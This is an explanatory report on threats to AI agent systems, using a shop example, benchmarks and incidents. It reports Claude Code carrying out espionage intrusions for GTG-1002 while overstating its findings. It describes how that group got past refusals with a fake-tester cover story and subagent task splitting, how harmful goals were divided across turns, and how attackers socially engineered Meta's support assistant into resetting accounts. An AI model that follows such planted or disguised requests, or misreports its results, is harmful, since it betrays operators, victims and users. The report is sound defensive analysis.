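# Security threats to AI agent systems from malicious users and compromised agents

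## What is an agent system, and whom does it trust?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools (programs that search files, send messages or move money) and reading the results. An agent system is one or more agents together with their tools, memory, permissions and the software that runs them. Its security depends on who can make it act, whose authority it acts with, and what information it relies on. Here, a component trusts a source when it acts on what the source sends without checking it further.

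An online shop might run three agents. A front-desk agent chats with customers, a records agent reads the shop's incoming email and order files, and a payments agent issues refunds of up to £200. The shop is the operator, meaning the organisation that deploys the system and sets its rules, and the customers are the users. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the agents handle the complaint without an employee. The front-desk agent asks the records agent what the files contain about the order. If the answer supports the complaint, the front-desk agent asks the payments agent for a refund.

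### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into text. The software around it, the harness, feeds the model its context, runs its tool calls and passes messages between agents. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new request.
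2. The model produces output, which is either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as opening an order file.
3. If the output requests a tool call, the harness runs it.
4. The harness appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

The cycle stops when the model produces an answer with no tool call in it. Anthropic gives an example in the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, in which a model repairs a program that fails its tests. In four passes, the model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then reports success. The user wrote one sentence at the start, and all the new text after that came from the tools or the model.

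Text that enters the prompt normally stays there. In Codex, each new prompt within a task begins with the entire previous prompt, unchanged, so a delivery note that an agent opened at the second step can still affect what it does at the ninth. When the context nears its size limit, however, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that this summary may omit specific instructions from early in the session, and advises putting lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads with every request.

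The harness can refuse a tool call after the model requests it and before it runs. Anthropic's toolkit lets an operator block particular tools, require a person's approval, or attach code that inspects each call and rejects some of them. When the code rejects a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result. A policy check is a test of this kind that runs outside the model and allows or refuses an action under fixed rules. Its decision need not depend on the text that led the model to attempt the action.

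### Memory, tool servers and subagents

Most working systems add more sources of text to this loop. One is persistent memory, which consists of stored notes that an agent reads in later sessions. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent components and their risks, lists two dangers: malicious data that enters the memory and keeps affecting the agent, and poor isolation between the memories of different users. The shop's records agent keeps notes about returning customers.

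Tool servers, which offer tools to agents, are another source. They often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to such servers. The server supplies a written description of each tool, and the harness puts it into the model's context, so the server's owner writes part of what the model reads. Google warns that deceptive descriptions can trick an agent into harmful actions. The harness may also guard these tools less closely than its own. Bolin explains that Codex confines its built-in command tool to a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach, but leaves MCP tools to enforce their own limits. A server can also change its list of tools during a conversation. The shop's records agent uses a courier company's tool server to look up deliveries.

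An agent may also receive information from other agents. An orchestrator is an agent that divides up a task, and a subagent is one that receives part of it. In the shop, the front-desk agent is the orchestrator. Anthropic recommends subagents partly because they save space in the orchestrator's context, since each subagent returns only its final response instead of a full transcript. This also weakens security, because the orchestrator doesn't see the evidence behind the response. The records agent tells the front-desk agent that the kettle arrived broken and that a refund is due, but doesn't pass on the email that led to this conclusion, so the front-desk agent can't check it.

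### Whose instructions count

An agent's context can contain text from many sources, so designers need a rule about which text can direct the agent. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, defines "principals" as the parties whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The principals it names are Anthropic, operators and users. The model should also consider the interests of third parties in a conversation, but it does not act on their behalf.

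Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the usual order of authority as developer, operator, user, environment. When instructions conflict, the higher source wins. The environment covers whatever the agent reads, such as web pages, emails and tool results. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has more levels: root rules that nobody can override, then OpenAI's own system messages, developers' instructions, users' instructions and adjustable defaults. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages come last and have no authority. OpenAI uses "developer" to mean a customer who builds an application on its models, so the shop is a developer in the *Model Spec* but an operator in Chu's ordering.

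Content that a model reads has no authority by default, but a principal can delegate authority to it through an instruction. A user who tells an agent to carry out the checklist in a file gives that file the user's own authority. If the shop instructs its records agent to follow the handling notes in each order file, anyone who can write a handling note gains some of the shop's authority, perhaps without the shop noticing.

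The order of authority describes how a model should behave but does not enforce that behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. Chu argues that most agent implementations in effect treat input from the environment as highly trusted, although it ranks last, because nothing enforces the order when tool results re-enter the context. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion". In the survey's abstract, Chu attributes every attack on tool use that it covers to this one cause, but writes "most" in a later caption. The weaker claim seems safer because Chu classified the 116 papers alone. Either way, the diagnosis is consistent with a known weakness, which is that models do not reliably separate instructions from data.

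An agent relies on the honesty of some parties who never instruct it, and a ranking of instructions leaves them out. Chu therefore lists six classes of actor and the trust each normally receives.

| Actor | Trust | What is at risk if the actor is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Highest | The model's training and the design of its standing instructions |
| Operator | High | The choice of tools, tool servers and software packages, and the logging policy |
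| User | Medium | Override attempts typed into the prompt, impersonation of other users |
| Peer agent | Bound to its role | Chains of trust between agents, attacks that spread from agent to agent, collusion |
| Supply-chain actor | None (assumed) | Hidden backdoors in models, poisoned packages and tool servers |
| Environment | Lowest | Instructions hidden in tool results, poisoned reference documents |

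A hostile operator and a hostile software supplier create different vulnerabilities that need different controls, so these classes can't be ranked on a single scale. The supply-chain class is unusual because its actors formally receive no trust, yet Chu also observes that systems treat the tools, packages and models they have installed as benign. The shop probably never decided to trust the engineers who maintain the courier's tool server, but it began trusting them in practice when it connected the server.

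### Malicious users, compromised agents and outsiders

A malicious user is someone with ordinary access to an agent who uses that access to cause harm or exceed their rights. In the shop, this might be a customer who claims a refund for a kettle that works. Chu classes such a person as a semi-trusted principal, whose access is legitimate but limited. The front-desk agent exists to act on customers' requests, so the attack comes through the channel the shop built for them.

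A compromised agent is one that an attacker steers while other components still treat it as legitimate. Suppose an attacker has gained influence over the records agent, which now reports damage that no file mentions. The front-desk agent handles the report like any other because it comes from the records agent. If the shop noticed and cut the records agent off, that agent would no longer meet the definition, even if the attacker could still steer it, because the front-desk agent would stop acting on its reports.

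An outsider who only plants content is in neither position, because they have no account with the shop and control none of its components. They send an email and wait for the records agent to read it. The attack fails if the agent treats the email only as a customer's letter, but if the agent follows instructions in the email and keeps reporting to the front desk, the outsider has turned it into a compromised agent. Planting content is thus one of several ways to compromise an agent, and the effect may appear immediately or in a session weeks later.

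One person can fall into more than one category, such as a customer who complains in the chat and also sends an email. If a malicious user talks the front-desk agent into passing on false statements, the payments agent is then dealing with a compromised agent.

Both users and outside attackers can use prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the flaw to developers who join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary divided the two. In direct prompt injection, a user types instructions meant to override the agent's rules. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. David C gives the example of a recruitment system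 that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant with no direct access to the system hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it.

A malicious user may not need prompt injection. The customer with the working kettle can falsely claim that it is broken, and a filter that looks for injected instructions would find none in that claim.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers named one part of this problem long before language models existed. A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story behind the term, with inessential details changed. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also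 kept usage statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to files in the directory SYSX. The billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. A customer learned that file's name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

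Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler could not refuse every file in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory, and refusing only the billing file, (SYSX)BILL, would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody widened the compiler's permissions. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from both the customer who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which one a given write should use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A customer who knows the billing file's name but has no capability for it cannot make the compiler write to it.

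The shop's payments agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its authority to pay comes from the shop, but the order number and amount come from the front-desk agent, which took them from a customer's complaint and the records agent's summary. The payment service checks the payments agent's credentials but receives no information about who asked for the money. It therefore processes a refund that nobody is owed in the same way as a legitimate one, even though, as at Tymshare, no single component has malfunctioned.

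An agent is arguably a worse deputy than a compiler. Tymshare's customer could choose where the compiler wrote, but the compiler's code determined what it did. Text that reaches a language model can influence both which tool it calls and the details of the call. David C describes these models as "inherently confusable" and argues that designers can mitigate the classical confused-deputy flaw but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of this one. On this view, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. With the payments agent, an attacker could issue refunds of £200 each. An agent with full access to a company's mailbox would allow much more harm.

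### Trust boundaries in the shop

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that do not deserve equal trust. The shop has eight trust boundaries, and its design depends on an assumption at each one.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What the design assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to front-desk agent | Chat messages | The person owns the account and describes the order honestly |
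| Email and order files to records agent | Letters from anyone, order data, customers' delivery notes | The text reports facts and gives no orders |
| Courier's tool server to records agent | Tool descriptions, tracking results | The descriptions are honest and the same as on the day of installation |
| Stored notes to records agent | Notes from earlier sessions | Nobody was steering the agent when it wrote them |
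| Records agent to front-desk agent | A short summary | The summary matches the files |
| Front-desk agent to payments agent | An order number, an amount, a request to pay | An earlier step has established that the refund is due |
| Payments agent to payment service | A refund request with credentials | Any request with valid credentials, for £200 or less, is legitimate |
| Front-desk agent to customer's browser | A formatted reply | The reply contains nothing harmful for the browser to load or run |

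Google treats the boundary between the agent system and the user's browser as critical, though it is easy to overlook because it handles output rather than input. An application displays the agent's output in a page the browser already trusts, so unsanitised output can leak data or run an attacker's code there.

The other assumptions depend on one another. The payments agent pays because the front-desk agent says the refund is due. The front-desk agent relies on the records agent's summary, which may be based on an email that any stranger could have sent. No component is responsible for independently checking that the refund is due. The payment service enforces the £200 limit on refunds, but it doesn't check whether the customer's kettle was ever broken.

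## Why can a model not reliably tell whose instructions it is reading?

An agent's harness usually has information about where each piece of text came from. In the shop, it fetched the customer's email with one tool, the courier's tracking record with another, and last month's notes from a file. The model receives much less information. Before each call, the harness joins the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the customer's message, the tool results and the stored notes into one long text. A program called a tokenizer then turns this text into tokens, which are numbered words or word fragments. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) describes the result as one undifferentiated sequence, with nothing to mark any part as the developer's instructions.

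Harnesses generally insert role markers, special tokens that show where the system prompt, a user's message or a tool result begins and ends. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence. A model learns in training that it should usually follow text after a system marker and usually not follow text after a tool marker, and other text can override this habit if it prompts the model strongly enough to do the opposite. A careful harness removes any genuine special tokens from an incoming email, but it can't stop the email from claiming, in ordinary words, to be a notice from management.

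### How planted text comes to steer the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which choose each new token by weighing up the tokens before it. In each of its many attention steps, the model computes a relevance score s for every earlier token and converts the scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

Softmax attention computes its weights with an exponential, which is never zero, so every unmasked token gets some weight, whoever wrote it. The scores depend on the text's content and position, and no term in the formula represents the writer's authority.

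*What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots the attention weights of an agent that followed an injected instruction. The weights peak over the description of the tool the agent called, the user's request, and the attacker's sentence. The peaks over the request and the attacker's sentence are much alike. The researchers acknowledge that attention weights are noisy and don't directly measure influence, so the plot supports the explanation without proving it.

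Databases once had a similar flaw. A website might build a database command by pasting in whatever a customer typed into a search box, so a customer could change the command by typing a fragment of the database's own language. Parameterised queries fix this. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the customer's text, and the database interprets the command before the program supplies the text as a value. The database compares that value with its records and never treats it as part of the command, however it is worded, so nobody has to judge whether the text looks suspicious.

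A language model has no such placeholder, and an ordinary agent probably couldn't have one, because the email is supposed to affect what the agent does. The shop wants the agent to change the address when a customer writes "please send the replacement to my office", but not to issue refunds when the same customer writes "please refund all my orders since March". Both are polite requests in plain English from the same sender, so the model has to infer which one the shop would want it to act on. Some designs set the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, but the agent then loses some of its ability to adapt to what it reads.

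### Teaching a model to rank its sources

The architecture doesn't enforce an order of authority among instructions, so developers try to train models to follow one. In an early attempt with GPT-3.5 Turbo, researchers at OpenAI split compound requests into parts, placed the parts at different levels of authority, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. When a lower-level instruction conflicted with a higher one, they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen the lower one.

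A later OpenAI method uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens those that score well, while an automated adversary keeps producing new conflicts between instructions. OpenAI reports that this training raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between the system prompt and the user, and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between a developer and a user. The score stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between the system prompt and the developer. Scores on science and mathematics questions held up, but the model's win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI presents these results under the heading "No capability regressions", but training the model to follow higher-ranked instructions may have made people like its answers somewhat less.

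Both companies publish the rules that this kind of training needs to teach. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a subagent's report returned as a tool result has no more authority than any other tool output. Under Anthropic's constitution, as published in January 2026, Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool outputs, or from agents that are not its principals, as information and not as directives. An orchestrator is a principal for its subagents, but what they send back to it doesn't count as a principal's instruction. If an agent without the authority to approve something relays an approval, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved it. Under that rule, the shop's payments agent would treat "the manager has agreed to this refund" as a claim it still has to check.

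Models follow these rules unevenly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an outside test of indirect injection. In a separate audit, the same model accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, so resisting a planted command and doubting a false claim of permission are evidently different skills.

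Chu calls this gap between rule and practice "principal trust inversion", meaning that agents put high trust in text from the environment although it ranks last. Tool outputs typically return to the context with no explicit sign of how far to trust them. In Chu's view, safety training doesn't correct this because it relies on single-turn data, whereas an agent may read a dozen tool results before it acts. The best current models reject nearly all the injected instructions that testers send them, so "inversion" overstates the problem in their case. They mostly follow the correct order of trust, but nothing ensures that they follow it every time.

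### How often injections succeed

Some of the most detailed figures for a late-2026 model come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, which runs public red-teaming competitions where contestants try to make models misbehave. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. Its 37 scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. In each, the attacker tries to make the model do something irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or move money. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the contestants' submissions and selected 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models.

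Anthropic reports that an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Most of the successes came in screen-based computer use, where the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use. The success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

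The attacks were fixed in advance and nobody had adjusted them to Fable 5.1, so the 1.0% measures resistance to attacks that had worked on other models. Anthropic says that models which contestants did target usually score worse because the attacks fit them, and it leaves those models out of the comparison for that reason. The single-attempt rate also rests on only five successful attacks. In 23% of the runs, a safety classifier handed the task to an older model, Opus 4.8, which the attackers beat once in 1,653 runs. They beat Fable 5.1 itself four times in 5,471 runs.

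OpenAI reports much higher success rates for indirect prompt injection than for direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated red-teamer succeeded against GPT-5.6, compared with 2.94% to 3.77% of indirect ones. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives October figures for a newer model of 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect, a failure rate of 2.87% on the indirect test. One explanation that fits this gap is that an agent can refuse a user's attempt to rewrite its rules and still do its job, but it has to act on some of what it reads in emails and web pages. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates come from different attacks, so the rates can't be used to rank the two companies' models.

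PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but its tasks look more like office work than a short test does.

### What repetition does to a small number

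An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that chance is about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Almost 100% |
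| 3% | 26.3% | 95.2% | Almost 100% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can give a figure that is too high or too low. The figure is too high when successes cluster in a few scenarios. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never works in the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but repeating the attack 100 times in a scenario picked at random still succeeds only 1% of the time. Test results show some of this clustering. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-based system without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts at 17.8% would have reached 78.6% after about eight. In some situations, the attack evidently kept failing however often it was repeated. An operator who suspends an account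 after a few suspicious messages also lowers the attacker's chance of success.

The formula gives too low a figure when the attacker learns from failed attempts. An attacker who sees which wording nearly worked can start the next attempt from there, so p rises over successive attempts.

Running many copies of one model also makes it more likely that they fail together. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. If a thousand agents each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, about ten would be compromised almost every time. If they all run the same model and respond alike, there might instead be a 1% chance that all of them are compromised and a 99% chance that none is. The average loss is the same, but losing all thousand agents at once could ruin a company that would survive losing ten.

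### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence tends to do well against the attacks its designers had in mind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Most had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning, methods that use the model's internal calculations, and human contestants. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. The defences protected models from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little about Fable 5.1 from this figure. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a near-zero success rate measured only against a fixed list of attacks.

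System cards now include tests in which the attacker adapts. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June card, gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. In February, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts on the older Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment. The later rates are more likely to be higher because the test was harder than because Anthropic's models became easier to fool, so rates from different cards don't show a trend. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes a method from a study of 14 models that uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time, which would make such comparisons easier to interpret.

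Detectors placed around the model face the same attackers. Anthropic runs probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and its coding product adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. An attack has to get past both. If each missed one attack in 20 and their mistakes were unrelated, the pair would miss one in 400, but an adaptive attacker looks for text that both miss. The measured benefit of safeguards varies a lot. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that they cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.6 from 80.41% to 7.43%. For the screen-based system, VentureBeat reports that they cut the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

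Gao and colleagues built a detector on the attention pattern described above. It locates the text that steered a tool call, looks up who supplied it, and checks whether that source has the authority the call requires. This means it can flag a harmless-looking sentence and should pass over a suspicious one that the model ignored. On two collections of attacks, it caught 93.4% of the unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the legitimate ones. If ten calls in every thousand were unauthorised, it would catch about nine and raise about 66 false alarms. It needs access to the model's internal weights on each token, which customers of closed models don't have.

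### Is training enough?

The case for training rests on how fast attack success rates have fallen. *Prompt Injection Robustness* compares Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Single attempts in computer use succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 0.43% against Mythos Preview. In browser tests without safeguards, the rate dropped from 80.41% to 0.68%. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5's score on a Gray Swan benchmark as the best yet seen. By September, on the updated benchmark, the rate after 15 attempts was 6.5% for Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, and 1.0% for Fable 5.1. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Rates differ widely between companies, which also counts against the idea that the shared token sequence alone determines how often models fail.

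Some of this progress is uncertain. The 0.68% rate is one success in 148, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.7%. OpenAI's indirect figures for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Sol are also close together, although the two tests may not match. Still, Anthropic's improvement is too large to be due to chance, and an attacker who used to need a few attempts may now need hundreds.

A lower failure rate does not make instruction ranking a security boundary, which is a point where a rule holds for every input, including inputs from someone who knows how the rule works. Willison reports in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, tested OpenAI's instruction ranking in GPT-4o mini in 2024 and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary". Rehberger advised developers not to depend on those instructions alone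 to protect data or control sensitive tools. GPT-4o mini is now out of date, but his advice did not depend on that model's particular failure rate.

Even a secret key can be guessed, but with a randomly chosen 128-bit key the chance is one in 2^128 for each guess, and an attacker can't improve it by being clever. The success rate of an injection, by contrast, is an average over attacks that people have already thought of. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% makes those attacks ten times less likely to work, but gives no guarantee about the next one, which may not even look like an attack. In its March 2026 guidance, as the security firm Penligent summarises it, OpenAI observes that effective injections increasingly resemble social engineering, and recommends designing systems so that a successful manipulation can do only limited damage.

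It seems right to rely on the model to reject most injections and on a refund limit to reduce the loss from each one that gets through. A front-desk agent that rejects 99.9% of injections saves the shop a lot of trouble in an ordinary week, and the £200 limit still caps each refund if an injection succeeds.

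## What can a malicious user make an agent do?

A model that ignored every planted instruction would still act on what its users ask, and some users mean harm. In one kind of misuse, a user directs an agent against people outside the system, as when a spy uses a coding agent to break into a company. This breaks the assumption that the user means well. In another kind, a user turns an operator's agent against the operator or its other users, which breaks the assumption that the person asking is entitled to make the request. In the shop, someone might tell the front-desk agent to send another customer's replacement kettle to a new address, a request that would be ordinary coming from the customer who bought it.

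The two problems need different checks. A spy may have a paid account and be entitled to use the tools on their own computer, so checking their identity helps little unless it also reveals their purpose. In the kettle case, the shop only needs to check whether the person in the chat owns the account.

### Agents aimed at outsiders

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

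Claude is trained to refuse obvious attacks, so the group first had to get past that training. Members of the group claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing. Companies do hire people to attack their own systems, and these testers run many of the same commands as spies, so Claude could not easily disprove the story from inside the conversation. The group's software also split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to subagents that never saw the whole plan.

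People chose the targets and approved the main escalations. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and using that code to get in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates from the timing and volume of requests that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but it saw only the part of the operation that went through Claude. The estimate also includes wasted work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check its results.

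Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, but the method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated used it. A Russian espionage group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. A lone French-speaking hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing election campaigns. The hacktivist worked for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model. The activity therefore appeared to come from the keys' owners, which shows that a provider can be wrong about who its user is as well as what the user wants.

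Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the likely harm. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, and they included only accounts with enough detail to classify.

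Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 560 of them developed malware with it, while only 54 used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 recognised attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, so a detector that counts suspicious techniques would have had trouble picking it out. It differed from those accounts in using software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another without waiting for a person.

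Anthropic now blocks individual requests for some prohibited activity, such as ransomware development, on its most capable models. For riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, it requires users to go through a verification programme for security professionals. This seems a sensible response to GTG-1002's cover story, because a user who claims to be a tester has to prove it outside the prompt. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in the period, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. That is encouraging, although attackers had less time to try these newer models.

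### Harmful goals in harmless pieces

A user can also divide a harmful goal across the turns of one conversation. Suppose an employee wants an office agent to destroy a company's archive. The agent might refuse a direct request, so the employee first asks it to list the folders in the archive, and some time later asks it to delete every folder on the list to free up space. Each request looks routine on its own. A filter that inspects only the latest message cannot detect that the list covers the whole archive, because that information appears several turns earlier.

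Limits on single actions have the same weakness. A customer who wants £600 from the shop could ask for three refunds of £200 on different days, and the payment service would allow each of them.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works on a benchmark of 365 harmful tasks that involve files, databases, a command line and several websites. The attacker is a user who knows which tools the agent has and controls the messages, but can't alter the model, the harness or the defence. An attack counts as successful once the agent completes the harmful goal, even if it refuses something afterwards.

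The researchers tested three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They compared their own defence, ReDiR, with two others, MAGE and ToolShield. MAGE keeps safety notes on the conversation and uses them to judge each action before it runs. ToolShield has the agent try out its tools in advance and record what is dangerous.

| Model | No defence | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
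| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.2% | 54.7% | 29.4% | 5.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.2% | 31.5% | 20.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 65.8% | 50.7% | 34.2% | 7.9% |

An agent can fail to complete a harmful task without refusing it. Without a defence, Ministral completed 48.2% of the tasks and deliberately stopped in 34.0%. The remaining 18% or so ended in other ways, such as an error or a timeout, and a more capable model might have finished some of them. With the ReDiR defence, Ministral deliberately stopped in 98.6% of the tasks.

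A model can often recognise a harmful goal when someone states it plainly, and ReDiR relies on this. The researchers restated the goal of each divided conversation as one explicit request, gave it to the same model, and kept the answers in which the model safely ended the task. They then left the underlying model unchanged and trained an add-on that condenses the original, divided conversation into eight vectors (lists of numbers), which steer the model towards the answer it gave to the explicit request. The add-on runs again before every action, so its summary changes as the conversation grows.

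The training used 55 of the 365 tasks, and all 55 involved files. The percentages in the table seem to cover all 365 tasks, including those 55, which would slightly overstate ReDiR's performance. But its attack success rate also stayed below 7% on eight other sets of tools not used in training, so it had learned something more general than a list of forbidden file operations.

ReDiR needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model doesn't have. It was also tested on attacks from an existing benchmark, so its rates may not hold against an attacker who studies the defence. It did much less against indirect prompt injection, cutting the success rate against Qwen only from 20.7% to 13.1% on a separate benchmark. A defence that detects where a user's requests are heading may therefore miss a single hostile sentence in an email. MAGE cut the rate to 1.2%, but the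 share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed fell from 83.5% to 69.1%.

Small open models are a poor guide to how often the strongest agents refuse harmful work. Anthropic's threat reports don't show that rate either, because they describe selected accounts that the company caught. But they do show that some of the company's widely used models carried out real attacks in 2026.

### The Instagram takeovers

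The clearest case of users turning an operator's agent against other users happened on Instagram. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced the global rollout of an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram, designed to resolve account problems "from start to finish". It could reset passwords and update profile settings, though some actions were available on Facebook first. In selected cases in the United States and Canada, it also began helping people who couldn't log in. Helping them is hard for any support desk because they can't prove who they are in the usual way, by logging in.

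By the end of May, instructions for abusing the assistant were circulating on the messaging service Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video from pro-Iranian hackers that showed the steps:

1. The attacker used a VPN, which makes internet traffic appear to come from another place, to seem to be near the target's home.
2. The attacker requested a password reset and chose to chat with the assistant.
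3. The attacker asked it to link the target's account to a new email address.
4. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code allowed a password reset.

In a short, polite message to the assistant, the attacker gave the target's username and the new email address and promised to send the code, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. The attacker's only deception in the message was pretending to own the account. The code proved only that the attacker could read their own email, though it looked like a security measure.

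According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, the system did not properly check that the email address supplied with a reset request matched the one on the account. As a result, it sent reset links to unfamiliar addresses that it should have rejected. MacRumors (2026) adds that Meta appeared to treat the user's location as evidence that they owned the account. Meta sometimes asked for a selfie as well, but attackers used AI to get past that check.

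The attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's Chief Master Sergeant with pro-Iranian images. They also took short usernames, which they claimed were worth more than half a million dollars. *Data Breach Notices* (Office of the Maine Attorney General, 2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and which Meta discovered on 31 May. 404 Media reported that Telegram users may have known of the flaw since March. In its letter, Meta calls its count of 37 people in Nebraska an upper bound, since some of them may have been owners recovering their own accounts. The national total is presumably an upper bound too.

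Attackers could request a reset for an account with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but they couldn't take it over, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). Meta said the same in its letter, as did the hackers in their own account. The second check was part of the login process, so persuading the assistant didn't remove it.

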